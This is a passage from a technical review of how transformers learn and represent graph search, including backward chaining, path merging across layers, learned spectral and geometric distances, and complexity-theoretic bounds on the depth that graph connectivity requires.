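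Yang and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches this solution when B starts at zero. The number of training steps needed to bring the error below ε grows roughly as 1/ε. The proof assumes that the vertices' vectors are mutually perpendicular and that in every training tree each vertex above the bottom level has exactly two children. The learned rule also works on unseen trees of other shapes if their labels come from the same set.

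Writing the path from root to goal is harder because a parent may have several children, so a simple lookup does not determine the next step. The model therefore writes the path backwards and then reverses it. One attention head finds the next vertex, and a second tracks the direction and switches it when the model reaches the root. Gradient descent finds this arrangement as well, although the number of training steps now grows roughly as 1/ε^(3/2). In experiments, the error approached zero on both tasks, including on test trees whose vertices had up to three children.

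The training examples in these proofs show every backward step, so the model does not have to learn to work backwards without being shown how. Brinkmann's model developed backward chaining even though it was trained only on paths from root to goal, and the theorems do not explain why.

In a follow-up, *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) train the model without demonstrations and reward it only for reaching the goal. They also hide the tree, so the model has to explore it one move at a time and has no list of edges to trace back through. The model learns depth-first search instead, with one head tracking the branches already tried and the other detecting dead ends and sending the model back up. After training on trees one and two levels deep, the model also succeeds on deeper ones.

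### Only one way back

Backward chaining is simple in these trees because exactly one edge leads into each vertex except the root, which avoids the choices that forward steps often require. The same is true of the chains in a star graph, and attention also runs backwards in some models trained on star graphs.

Mazes lack this advantage, even without loops, because their connections run both ways. A model that traces back from the goal can meet a fork at any junction, and a deduction head alone could not tell which neighbouring cell leads to the start. Finding backward chaining in trees is therefore not good evidence that the maze-solvers use it.

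General directed graphs cause a similar problem. In the simplest random graphs in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, up to four edges can lead into the same vertex. A deduction head would match all of them about equally well and copy a mixture of their sources. Up to sixteen vertices could lie two steps back, so the model would have to keep track of a set of vertices.

Brinkmann's group trained six-layer models with four heads per layer to find paths in directed graphs, but the models had too many interacting components for the group to work out their method. The researchers suspect that their tree model was unusually easy to interpret because it had only one head per layer. They studied that model in the most detail, and the attention patterns of several others suggest similar but not identical uses of register tokens. Saparov and colleagues were able to analyse a model trained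 on directed graphs, and found that it stores a set of reachable vertices for each vertex and merges these sets, so its reach can double with every layer.

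## Merging sets of reachable vertices, with reach doubling per layer

The model that Saparov and colleagues analysed merges sets of reachable vertices, so it can look much further ahead than a deduction head, which steps back one edge per layer.

### The model and its graphs

Saparov's group trained the model on directed acyclic graphs, in which no path returns to its starting vertex. The model's choice of next vertex counts as correct if it lies on any path to the goal. The graphs have up to 41 vertices, and each lookahead from 1 to 20 appears equally often in the training data. After training on 883 million examples, the model was right at least 96% of the time at every lookahead.

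The network has six layers with one attention head each, no causal mask and a stated hidden size of 16. Each input vector joins two one-hot codes (lists of zeros with a single one), one for the token and one for its position. The position code alone has 128 numbers, so the hidden size of 16 presumably refers only to the additional space. Keeping the codes separate makes the network easier to study because researchers can change a vertex's label without changing its position.

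### Eight edges in four layers

Suppose that, in the two-chain graph with goal 9, each vertex's token collects the vertices from which it can be reached. In each layer, it copies the set held by the vertex at the far edge of its own set:

| Layer | Vertex 9 copies the set of | Vertices known to lead to 9 | Edges covered by merging | Edges covered by backward chaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 | 0 |
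| 2 | 8 | 7 and 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 5 to 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 to 8 | 8 | 3 |

The longer jumps work because all the other vertices are merging in the same way. By the third layer, vertex 7 has collected 5 and 6, so vertex 9 gets both in one copy. After ℓ layers, merging can cover 2^(ℓ−1) edges. With six layers, that is 32 edges, compared with 5 for plain backward chaining.

After the fourth layer, the set at vertex 9 contains 2 but not 10, which is what the model needs to choose its first step. The search can also run forwards, with each token collecting the vertices it can reach. After four layers, the set at vertex 2 would then contain 9, and the set at vertex 10 would not.

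A head can merge sets by attending to a token whose set overlaps with the current token's set, or to a vertex one step beyond that set. Several edges leading into one vertex are less of a problem here than for a deduction head, because copying a mixture from several tokens produces roughly the union of their sets, which is what the algorithm requires.

Breadth-first search keeps only one set of reachable vertices, which grows outwards from the start, and needs eight rounds in this graph. Path merging needs four layers, but it keeps a separate set for each of the seventeen vertices, and most of these sets are irrelevant to the answer. This would be wasteful on an ordinary computer, but a transformer processes all its tokens in parallel anyway.

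Reach can triple rather than double with each layer in the simplified transformers of Ye and colleagues, which work on undirected graphs. If two vertices 2r edges apart each hold the set of vertices within r edges, their sets share at least one vertex, and copying one set to the other vertex extends that vertex's reach to 3r.

### Reconstructing the computation

To test whether the trained model works this way, Saparov and colleagues developed a method that reconstructs the model's computation on one input at a time, without assuming an algorithm in advance. The method's basic unit is an attention link, through which a head copies information from one token to another in a particular layer.

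The method starts with the links into the last token in the last layer. The researchers set each link's attention weight to zero, then to the largest weight in its row, and recompute the score of the model's answer each time. They count a link as important if either change lowers the score by more than 0.4. They try the large value because some heads attend strongly to every token except one, and the information comes from that token. In earlier layers, a link is also important if changing it noticeably shifts the weight of an important link in the last layer.

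The researchers then test what each important link depends on. They replace a vertex's label with one that does not occur in the graph, or blank out one position code, and measure how much this changes the match between the link's query and key. They freeze the attention patterns of all earlier layers so that the change can act only through the contents of the vectors. For example, if replacing label 7 alters the query, the receiving token must contain information about vertex 7, and the head must be using it.

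Finally, they chain the links together from the input upwards. At first, each token contains only its own label and position. A link counts as explained if the tokens at both ends already contain everything it depends on. The receiving token then gains the features involved. They drop any link that does not lead to the output through other explained links. The remaining links form a computation graph, a record of which tokens passed which information to which others on the way to the answer.

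The researchers apply the idea of path merging only when they interpret these graphs. They keep the links that merge two sets and those that copy from vertices reachable from the start or the goal, and discard the rest. They count an input as explained by path merging if, for every vertex on the path from start to goal, a chain of merges leads from its token in the first layer to the last token in the last layer.

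They applied this to 2,000 new inputs, 100 for each lookahead from 1 to 19 and 100 simple random graphs. Path merging explained 92% to 99% of the inputs in each group. In an untrained network with random weights, it explained 5% of the random graphs, 5% of the inputs at lookahead 1 and none at higher lookaheads, so the method does not find merges in just any network.

A smaller analysis gives more direct evidence of doubling. In 100 graphs with a lookahead of 9, the researchers recorded the distance back along the path from each vertex to the one it copied from. This distance was mostly one vertex in the first and second layers, two in the third, and four in the fourth. These are the jumps in the table above, so this model searches backwards from the goal.

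A second model, trained only on lookaheads up to 12, mostly merged backwards in layers 1 and 4 and forwards in layers 2 and 3. Saparov and colleagues suggest the direction may depend on a model's random initial weights. But the two models also had different training data, so the comparison cannot separate these two possible causes.

### Why the model trained up to 12 stops at 14

Reach doubles only if each merge joins the largest sets available at that layer. Saparov and colleagues call such merges maximal. In the model trained on lookaheads up to 20, between 69% and 86% of merges were maximal, depending on the lookahead. In the remaining merges, at least one of the two sets was smaller than it could have been.

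According to the researchers, the model does not do better because training does not require it. The lookaheads in training do not line up with powers of two, and six layers can cover more distance than any training graph requires. A model trained only on lookaheads up to 12 can reach 8 edges in four layers and then add only 4 more. Always merging the largest sets would extend its reach to 16 in the fifth layer but would not lower its training loss.

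This would account for how the second model generalises:

| Lookahead | Accuracy, trained up to 20 | Accuracy, trained up to 12 | Explained by merging, trained up to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 99% | 100% | 99% |
| 13 | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| 14 | 99% | 96% | 97% |
| 15 | 99% | 84% | 95% |
| 16 | 99% | 67% | 92% |
| 17 | 98% | 53% | 87% |
| 18 | 97% | 53% | 86% |
| 19 | 98% | 50% | 84% |

The second model's accuracy starts to fall soon after the longest lookahead it trained on. From 17 onwards it is about 50%, which is chance, because 41 vertices leave room for only two branches of that length. If the model had learned to double its reach at every layer, lookaheads of 15 and 16 should be no harder for it than 12. It has apparently learned merges that cover the distances in its training data and slightly longer ones.

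The explanation is plausible, but the merge counts alone don't establish it. At lookaheads of 17 to 19, 78% to 80% of the second model's merges were maximal, compared with 84% to 86% of the first model's. That difference is small compared with the accuracy gap of more than 40 percentage points. A single short merge in the wrong place could break a long path, but the study does not trace individual failures to individual merges.

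### What "explained" leaves open

The last column of the table also shows a weakness in the criterion. At a lookahead of 17, the method finds a complete chain of merges in 87% of inputs, but the model answers only 53% correctly. The gap is wider for a third model, trained on simple random graphs where long lookaheads are extremely rare. At a lookahead of 5, path merging explained 88% of its inputs, but it answered only 26% correctly. Both models must therefore get many of the explained inputs wrong.

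This can happen because the criterion tests only whether merges carry information from every vertex on the correct path to the last token, not whether those merges determine the answer. Information about a wrong branch may reach the last token in the same way, and the model may then pick the wrong branch. The high share is stronger evidence for the model trained up to 20, which is nearly always right, but even there the criterion cannot rule out that something else determined the choice.

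Other methods may well operate alongside merging. The model trained on lookaheads up to 12 correctly answers every test question with a lookahead of 1, but path merging explains only 76% of those inputs. Either the analysis misses some links or the model solves many of the easiest cases another way. Saparov and colleagues say the model may use additional algorithms or heuristics on some examples. They also did not test whether editing a stored set, such as by adding a vertex, would change the answer as predicted. The maze researchers ran this kind of test by editing the network's internal state to open a wall.

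The test is also limited by the compute it requires, because the number of forward passes grows as L·n²·m·F, for L layers, n input tokens, m inputs and F altered features. For one 128-token input to the six-layer model, L·n² is about 98,000. For a 100-layer model with a 10,000-token prompt, it would be ten billion, before multiplying by the number of features. Looking for path merging in a large language model will require a test that uses fewer forward passes.

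### Later evidence for and against

Dai, Lo and colleagues found merging with a different technique in *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing* (2025). They trained small five-layer models with a causal mask, then replaced the feed-forward networks with substitutes that are easier to interpret and traced which features influenced each prediction. For example, when one model had to find a path from vertex 4 to vertex 7, it combined the edges 4–5 and 5–7 and predicted 5. In sparser graphs, much of this merging took place in the first two layers, while in denser graphs it relied more on the third.

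This is only partial support. A path of two edges cannot show whether reach doubles, since advancing one edge per layer would be just as fast. The training graphs were also all pieces of one larger graph, and Dai and colleagues found that the models' predictions drew on memorised edges as well as those in the prompt.

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) found evidence for a different strategy in *The Depth Ceiling*. They trained eight-layer models with a causal mask on star graphs, with each model seeing chains of only one length. They then measured the share of the last token's attention to edges that went to edges on the correct path, which would be 1/k if a model attended evenly to k branches. In the models that solved graphs with three or more branches, the share was well above 1/k, and the attention moved along the path in order from layer to layer. They conclude that these models seem to trace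 back from the goal.

This does not contradict the earlier result, because the models, graphs and training data were different. The successful models needed to look only three edges ahead, so learning a method faster than one edge per layer would have helped them little. The measure also covers only the last token, while path merging happens largely at other tokens. A model that merged sets backwards from the goal might produce similar attention at the last token.

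One lookup per layer may also be the best available method on some tasks. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* proves that if a model's attention pattern does not depend on the entity in the question, the product of its layers, width, heads and numerical precision must grow in proportion to the number of facts it chains. This lower bound does not apply to path merging on a graph in the prompt, where attention depends on what each token has collected so far.

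*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows that a transformer can carry out path merging by specifying the weights for one without a causal mask. Each edge's token keeps a count for every vertex, and only whether the count is above zero matters. The first layer assembles the edges, the second collects neighbours, and the last chooses a move. Each layer in between doubles the reach, so a network of k layers can look 1 + 2^(k−3) edges ahead.

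With six layers, the hand-built network handles 9 edges, while Saparov's trained model handled 20. The trained network must therefore use its layers more efficiently, though only the hand-built one is guaranteed to work on every graph. Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can find a search method, but only for a two-layer network that writes out a depth-first search step by step. No proof yet explains why training led Saparov's model to merge sets.

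The two-layer models in *Spectral Journey* (2025) find shortest paths by comparing distances between learned vectors, so not every path-finding model builds up its answer over many layers.

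## Choosing the next step by learned distance instead of search

A model can choose the right first step without tracing a path if it has a good measure of distance. Suppose it gives every vertex a position in some space, so that vertices separated by fewer edges lie closer together. At each step, it then only has to move to the current vertex's neighbour that lies nearest the goal. Finding that neighbour takes the same computation whether the goal is two edges away or twenty, so the number of layers does not have to grow with the lookahead.

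The hard part is building the space. If the graph is in the prompt, the model has to build the space within the forward pass. If the model trains on one fixed graph, it can build the space gradually during training and store it in the weights. The evidence is much better for the second case.

### Distances between edges

*Spectral Journey* trained two-layer transformers to write out shortest paths in connected, undirected graphs of 3 to 10 vertices, with loops allowed. The prompt listed the edges with a separator token after each one, and the labels and order changed every time. The models reached 99.42% accuracy on about 500,000 test examples, all from unseen graphs. One-layer models could not learn the task.

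The researchers found no sign of dynamic programming, which computes long distances from shorter ones. During training, the model first learned paths of a single edge, then improved on all longer paths together. If it had been building up distances one edge at a time, it would more likely have learned the shorter of those paths first.

In the second layer, one kind of head attends to the separators of edges that touch the current vertex, and another kind attends to the separators of edges that touch the goal. The first kind also attends less to the edge the path has just used, which would discourage the model from turning back. If the vectors at these separators encode how far apart two edges are, the model has enough information to pick the next step.

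To test this, the researchers compared the vectors with a standard way of giving edges coordinates. It starts from the line graph, which has one vertex for each edge of the original graph and joins two vertices if their edges share an endpoint. The normalised Laplacian of the line graph is a matrix with ones on the diagonal, −1/√(dᵢdⱼ) wherever i and j are neighbours, and zeros elsewhere, where dᵢ is the number of neighbours of i. An eigenvector of this matrix has one number per edge, and multiplying it by the matrix only scales it, by a factor called its eigenvalue. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues tend to give nearby edges similar numbers. The k eigenvectors with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues give each edge k coordinates.

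The researchers turned this into an algorithm, Spectral Line Navigation:

1. Compute the k coordinates of every edge.
2. Measure the straight-line distance from each edge at the current vertex to each edge at the goal.
3. Find the closest pair, cross its edge at the current vertex, and repeat from step 2 until the path reaches the goal.

For a small example, take the two-chain graph, make its edges undirected and cut each chain to two edges. Vertex 1 then leads to 2 and 3 on one side and to 10 and 11 on the other. The line graph is a row of four, and its normalised Laplacian is

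```
          2–3     1–2     1–10    10–11
2–3       1      −0.71    0       0
1–2      −0.71    1      −0.5     0
1–10      0      −0.5     1      −0.71
10–11     0       0      −0.71    1
```

The smallest non-zero eigenvalue is 0.5, and its eigenvector gives the four edges the coordinates 0.58, 0.41, −0.41 and −0.58. Suppose the goal is vertex 3, whose only edge, 2–3, has coordinate 0.58. From vertex 1, edge 1–2 is 0.17 away from edge 2–3, and edge 1–10 is 0.99 away. The algorithm therefore takes the closer edge to vertex 2 and then moves to vertex 3.

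One coordinate is not always enough. If each chain has four edges and the goal is vertex 5, the algorithm reaches vertex 3 and then turns back, because the edge behind it (2–3, at 0.33) is closer to the goal's edge (4–5, at 0.38) than the edge ahead is (3–4, at 0.48). Adding the second coordinate fixes this.

### Whether the model uses these distances

Spectral Line Navigation, run without a neural network, scored 99.32% on the test set. A single coordinate was enough for about 80% of the graphs. For the others, the researchers increased the number of coordinates, k, apparently graph by graph until the path was correct. If so, the score partly depends on knowing the answer, and a fixed rule for choosing k might do worse.

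Even without this problem, the match between 99.32% and 99.42% would prove little. Any two methods that are nearly always right will nearly always agree, and breadth-first search would match the model just as well. Checking whether the algorithm and the model fail on the same graphs would be more informative. The model's failures are concentrated in graphs where other paths are only slightly longer than the shortest one.

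The embeddings give more direct evidence. The researchers compared the distances between all pairs of edge vectors after the first layer with the spectral distances. The cosine similarity peaked at 0.91 to 0.93 for models with one, two or four heads, and at 0.83 for the model with eight. But the researchers first averaged each model's distances over 100 relabelled and reshuffled copies of each graph, so the figures do not show how accurate the distances are on any one prompt.

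It is also hard to see how one layer could compute spectral coordinates. The separator token is the same for every edge, so its query in the first layer cannot depend on which vertices the edge joins. The head therefore cannot attend selectively to other edges that share a vertex with this one, and the causal mask hides all later edges. A vector that recorded only an edge's two endpoints would tend to place edges with a common vertex closer together, which could account for some of the correlation.

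A test of model width gives some further support. A ten-vertex graph can have up to 45 edges, so the researchers predicted that a model would need vectors of more than 45 numbers to represent the Laplacian. Models with 64 numbers learned the task, while models with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. However, a model that stored the edges in some other form might also fail at the smaller width.

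None of this shows that the model uses the distances. A causal test could replace the vector of an edge at the goal with the vector of an edge elsewhere and check whether the path turns towards the new place. The taxi study similarly changed the taxi's encoded position.

The small graphs make it even harder to rule out search. The correct path and the longest wrong branch must fit into ten vertices, so by the lookahead formula no first step can need a lookahead above 4. A path of nine edges uses all ten vertices and leaves no choice at the first step.

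### One graph stored in the weights

*ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) removed the graph from the prompt, so its models had to rely on their weights for all information about the edges. The models trained on many paths through a single directed graph, each preceded by its start and goal, and then had to find paths between new pairs of vertices.

The researchers proved that one layer with one head is enough for this if the vectors are about as long as the number of vertices. They also analysed how a simplified version of such a model learns. At vertex i with goal j, it gives each possible next vertex k the score

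M(i,k) + V(j,k)

where M and V are tables of learned weights. Ideally, M is high if an edge leads from i to k, and V is high if k can reach j. The vertex with the highest total is then a legal step that leads towards the goal, and the model needs no search to find it.

Training fills in M for every edge that appears in the data. It fills in V(j,k) only if k appears after the start of a training path to j. If the data includes paths to j but k is never the next vertex on any of them, every update lowers V(j,k), even if k can reach j.

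Suppose that in the two-chain graph, the training paths include one from 1 to 5 and one from 5 to 9, but none to 9 that starts before 5. For goal 9, V is then high only for vertices 6 to 9. The model has learned that 1 leads to 2 and 10, but V is low for both, so its choice between them is a guess, even though the training paths include both halves of the route.

The trained models attended almost entirely to the goal when choosing the next vertex, at least on graphs small enough for them to solve well. Their weights for reachable but unseen pairs were almost the same as those for unreachable pairs. Using six layers and six heads did not solve the problem.

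Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, measured the effect on random 100-vertex graphs. They grouped test pairs by the number of steps from the start to a vertex that had appeared in training on a path to the goal. They also tested a model trained to predict both the next vertex and the one after it. An additional six-layer module, which received the true next vertex, made the second prediction.

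| Steps to a vertex seen on the way to the goal | Next vertex only | Also the vertex after next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.6% | 94.6% |
| 1 | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| 2 | 63.8% | 72.6% |
| 3 or more | 30.8% | 43.8% |

Predicting two steps ahead helps because it can raise V for a vertex that leads to another vertex already known to reach the goal. This extends the table backwards, but the model still fails on most of the hardest pairs. Its successes on those pairs may not come from transitivity, since any valid path counts as correct and a guessed neighbour may also lead to the goal.

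Wang and colleagues also trained models on Blocksworld, a planning puzzle about stacking blocks, by treating its 73 arrangements of four blocks as vertices. Accuracy was close to 100%. But in every test pair, the start was at most one step from a vertex seen in training on the way to the goal, so this result doesn't test the weakness they had found.

### Grids and separate chains

A table like V cannot fill its gaps, but a model that places the vertices well in a space can infer from their positions that one reaches another, even if it has never seen the pair together. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others*, Roy and Saparov (2025) tested which graphs allow this. Their four-layer models received two vertices of a fixed graph and answered whether a path leads from the first to the second. They trained the models on all pairs except a small test set.

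In a directed grid, every edge increases one coordinate by one. A path from u to v exists exactly when each of v's coordinates is at least as large as the matching coordinate of u, so a model that learned the coordinates could answer every question by comparing them. Test accuracy was close to 100% on a two-dimensional grid with 100 vertices. It was much lower on a five-dimensional grid of the same size, but recovered when that grid had 400 vertices.

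Graphs made of separate chains were harder. With 100 vertices, the models were nearly always right on one or five chains, but accuracy fell at ten chains and further at fifteen and twenty. Wider vectors did not help. With ten chains, accuracy was about 60% for 50 vertices and 80% for 100. By comparison, a model that always answered no would have scored at least 67%, because at most a third of the test pairs were connected.

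Roy and Saparov argue that separate chains are difficult because they do not fit easily into a low-dimensional space. But two coordinates are enough for any number of chains. For the chains A→B→C and D→E→F, for example, the positions could be

A (1,4), B (2,5), C (3,6), D (4,1), E (5,2), F (6,3).

Both coordinates increase along each chain, while a node on one chain always has one larger and one smaller coordinate than a node on another. The comparison that works for a grid therefore works here too. These chains count as a two-dimensional grid under the study's definition.

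The difficulty must lie in learning the positions, and a shortage of connected pairs may explain it. A ten-by-ten grid has 2,925 connected pairs, while ten chains of ten vertices have only 450. Ten chains of twenty vertices have 1,900, and accuracy on them was close to 100%. Roy and Saparov also attribute this improvement to the extra examples.

### Star graphs with thousands of branches

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest evidence that a model can choose a first step by learned distance. Transformers trained by next-token prediction fail on even small star graphs in the prompt, so the researchers trained models to store one very large star graph in their weights instead. The models saw every edge in both directions, each as a separate two-token example. They also learned to produce the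 path from the centre to a given endpoint for 75% of the branches, and were tested on the other 25%.

On graphs with up to 50,000 vertices, the models chose the right first vertex with accuracy as high as 100%. With 10,000 branches, a random guess would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. The models succeeded even when the path examples trained them to predict only the first vertex. The test branches share only the centre with the training branches, so the models could not have reused pieces of known paths.

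The researchers contrast two ways a network could store the edges. Let Φ(u) be the vector of vertex u. In associative memory, the vectors are arbitrary and a separate matrix W records which vertices are neighbours, so the score for v given u is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v).

Finding the first vertex from the endpoint then takes one lookup per edge. The researchers argue that learning such a chain of lookups from its final result alone should take time that grows exponentially with its length. In geometric memory, the vectors themselves reflect the graph, and the score is simply

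Φ(u) · Φ(v).

If all the vertices of a branch have similar vectors, the model only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches the endpoint's, which takes one comparison however long the branch is.

The trained vectors had this structure, with the endpoint and first vertex of a branch closer to each other than to those of other branches, even on branches the models had never seen as complete paths. The pattern also appeared when the models trained only on edges, though it was weaker in the transformer. When the researchers froze the vectors at arbitrary values, the models failed to learn the task. This is better evidence than a correlation, although the experiment intervened on training rather than on a finished model.

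Separate edges can produce this larger pattern because of a property of the adjacency matrix A, which has a one for each pair of neighbours. For an undirected graph, A can be written in terms of its eigenvectors eᵢ and eigenvalues λᵢ. Multiplying A by itself ℓ times counts the routes of ℓ steps between vertices, and gives

A^ℓ = Σᵢ λᵢ^ℓ eᵢeᵢᵀ

As ℓ grows, the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues dominate. Vectors built mainly from these eigenvectors therefore contain information about vertices many steps apart, even though the data lists only neighbours. In a simplified two-layer network, Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that training favours a few such eigenvectors.

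It is unclear why full transformers develop this geometric structure. On tiny graphs, a wide network could fit the edges as a lookup table in two training steps, while the geometry took about 100. On sparse graphs like these, the geometry is also not much more compact than the table.

The result seems to conflict with ALPINE, where the models could not combine known paths. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suspect that the ALPINE models failed because they trained only on paths and not on separate edges. But Zhong and colleagues included every edge as a one-step path and still found the same weakness, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Zhong's edges appeared in only one direction, however, and Noroozizadeh's group found reverse edges critical on large star graphs. Noroozizadeh's transformer also had twelve layers, while Zhong's baseline had one. Nobody has tested these differences one at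 a time on the same graph.

Star graphs also suit this method unusually well, since each branch can form its own cluster and there is only one real choice. With a fork added at every vertex along the branches, accuracy stayed above chance but was much lower if the test branches shared no part with the training branches.

### Telling a distance rule from search

High accuracy on long paths is therefore not enough to show that a model searches. The number of layers can help distinguish search from learned distance. Path merging can cover only two edges in two layers, so a two-layer model that reliably handled a lookahead of 20 would have to be using another method. The graphs in *Spectral Journey* are too small to provide this evidence.

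Mistakes can also help distinguish search from following learned distances. A model that searches should fail when it must look further ahead than its layers can cover, even if the graph is otherwise simple. If a model follows learned distances, it should fail where those distances are misleading, such as at a dead end separated from the goal by a single wall. The model that headed straight for the goal in five-by-five grids would be vulnerable to such dead ends if the grids had walls.

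A third test is to change the graph, for example by adding a shortcut in the prompt. A model that searches the prompt can use the shortcut immediately, as the maze-solving models did when researchers opened a wall in their internal representation of the maze. A model that relies only on distances stored in its weights will keep taking the old route until further training changes those distances.

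## How many layers graph connectivity requires

How far a transformer can search depends on its number of layers, however it is trained. Theorists have studied this mostly for graph connectivity. They have proved that logarithmic depth is enough, meaning that the number of layers only has to grow with the logarithm of the graph's size. They also believe that the number of layers cannot grow more slowly than this unless the network is very wide, but that rests on unproved conjectures.

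### Squaring the adjacency matrix

A simple parallel method for connectivity is repeated squaring. Take the chain 1→2→3→4→5 and write a one in row i, column j if an edge leads from i to j or if i and j are the same vertex. Squaring this table twice gives the other two:

```
up to 1 edge       up to 2 edges      up to 4 edges
   1 2 3 4 5          1 2 3 4 5          1 2 3 4 5
1  1 1 0 0 0       1  1 1 1 0 0       1  1 1 1 1 1
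2  0 1 1 0 0       2  0 1 1 1 0       2  0 1 1 1 1
3  0 0 1 1 0       3  0 0 1 1 1       3  0 0 1 1 1
4  0 0 0 1 1       4  0 0 0 1 1       4  0 0 0 1 1
5  0 0 0 0 1       5  0 0 0 0 1       5  0 0 0 0 1
```

Each new table has a one for i and j if the previous table links i to k and k to j for some midpoint k. For example, the second table links 1 to 3 and 3 to 5, so the third links 1 to 5. This is ordinary matrix multiplication, except that every positive count becomes a one.

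After r rounds, the table covers all paths of up to 2^r edges. A path that never revisits a vertex has at most n−1 edges, so ⌈log₂ n⌉ rounds are enough for any graph with n vertices, or 10 rounds for a thousand vertices and 20 for a million. Each round takes n³ checks, because there are n² pairs and n possible midpoints for each. None of these checks depends on another from the same round, so a parallel machine can do them all at once. The path merging that Saparov and colleagues found in a trained model doubles its reach in a similar way.

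### A transformer that does the squaring

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a transformer can carry out this method. Their network has 17 initial layers, a pair of layers that it runs ⌈log₂ n⌉ times, and one final layer. The same weights give the right answer for directed and undirected graphs of any size.

The input lists the adjacency matrix with one token per entry, followed by n³ blank padding tokens and then the start and the goal. Each padding token stands for one combination of i, k and j. In the first layer of the repeated pair, each padding token looks up the entries for (i,k) and (k,j) and records whether both are ones. In the second layer, the token for (i,j) attends to the n padding tokens with the same i and j, and records a one if both entries were ones for any midpoint k. The final layer reads the entry for the start and the goal.

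Most of the initial layers do bookkeeping, such as computing which vertices each token represents from its position in the input, which requires integer division. The padding tokens come after the matrix, so a causal mask would prevent the matrix tokens from receiving the padding tokens' results. Some of the attention heads therefore don't use a mask.

The total is 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. From this, Merrill and Sabharwal derive the corollary that d layers are enough for graphs with up to

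2^((d−20)/2)

vertices. With 40 layers that is 1,024 vertices, and with 60 it is about a million, since every two additional layers double the size. (The corollary rounds generously. An exact count gives twice as many vertices for any even d.)

In practice, padding would limit the size of the graph long before the number of layers did. A graph with 1,024 vertices needs more than a billion padding tokens. The smaller Llama 3.1 language model has 32 layers, enough for 128 vertices by the exact count, but it would also need about two million padding tokens and some heads without a causal mask.

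The corollary also gives no useful guarantee for networks with 20 layers or fewer, although Saparov's six-layer model learned to search graphs with up to 41 vertices. The fixed 18 layers come from this construction, which has to work at every size with the same weights. The logarithmic growth matters more, and it does not depend on every detail of the design. Merrill and Sabharwal assumed that the network stores numbers with more digits as the input grows, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that fixed precision is enough if the width grows with the logarithm of the input length.

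### Why a fixed number of layers is believed insufficient

Researchers usually compare transformers with circuits to argue that no transformer with a fixed number of layers, such as 50, can solve connectivity for graphs of every size.

A threshold gate outputs a one if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. The class TC0 consists of the problems that circuits of such gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates at most polynomial in the input length n. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in earlier work that these circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, as long as its width is also polynomial in n and it stores numbers with about log n bits. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) explain in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* that the proof works because an attention head computes a weighted average,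 and threshold circuits can do the necessary additions and divisions in a fixed number of layers.

The class L consists of the problems that a computer can solve with a working memory proportional to log n bits, where n is the size of the input. The computer can reread the input any number of times, but it can store only a handful of vertex labels and counters. In a graph with a million vertices, each label takes 20 bits. Breadth-first search needs more memory than this because it has to store every vertex it has visited. Omer Reingold found a method that decides connectivity in undirected graphs within the limit.

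NL is defined the same way, except that the computer may also guess, and the answer is yes if any series of guesses succeeds. Directed connectivity is in NL because the computer only has to store the current vertex and a step counter. It guesses each next edge and stops at the goal or after n steps. In the two-chain graph, it would guess vertex 2 at the fork and then have no more choices to make. TC1 is the class of problems that threshold circuits of logarithmic depth can solve. It includes directed connectivity because these circuits can do repeated squaring.

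Undirected connectivity is complete for L, and directed connectivity is complete for NL, which means that a simple conversion turns any problem in either class into the corresponding connectivity problem. *Lost in Tokenization* (2026) uses this in a short proof by contradiction. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could solve undirected connectivity, then threshold circuits of fixed depth could solve it too. Those circuits could then solve every problem in L, so TC0 and L would be the same class.

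Everything so far is proven, but concluding that no such transformer exists requires assuming that TC0 and L are different, which nearly all complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. For directed graphs, assuming that TC0 differs from NL is enough, and this is slightly safer because NL contains L. The comparison by Altabaa and colleagues shows that no conjecture is necessary for transformers whose heads each attend to exactly one position, but real attention can spread over many positions, which makes it more powerful.

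Even if TC0 and L differ, this argument only rules out a fixed number of layers, not one that grows extremely slowly, such as log log n.

### One ring or two

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) derives a growth rate for the number of layers by comparing transformers with massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of how a large cluster of computers divides up a job. Each machine holds a small part of the input. In every round, it can perform any computation on the data it holds, then exchange messages with other machines, sending and receiving no more than fits in its memory. An algorithm's efficiency is measured by the number of rounds it takes.

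A transformer works in much the same way if each token is a machine and each layer is a round. Attention delivers the messages, and the feed-forward network does the local computation. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that each system can simulate the other. A transformer with R+1 layers can reproduce any R-round procedure if it is wide enough for the machines' memory. A cluster can reproduce L transformer layers in a number of rounds proportional to L, using one set of machines for the tokens, another to compare the query and key of each pair of tokens, and a third to deliver the results.

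Results about clusters therefore also apply to transformers. Coy and Czumaj gave an algorithm in *Deterministic Massively Parallel Connectivity* (2021) that finds the connected pieces of an undirected graph in about log D rounds, where D is the largest diameter of any piece. It follows that a transformer can do this with a number of layers proportional to log D, and its width can grow as slowly as any small power of the input length N. The depth depends on the diameter and not directly on the number of vertices, so a huge graph in which all vertices are close together needs few layers. (Ye and colleagues prove an exact limit of 3^L edges for L layers in their simplified transformers.)

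The lower bound comes from the problem of deciding whether a graph with n vertices is one large cycle or two cycles of half the size. Every vertex has exactly two neighbours, so any short path looks the same in both cases. Each machine stores the neighbours of only some of the vertices, and the machines must work together to determine how many cycles there are.

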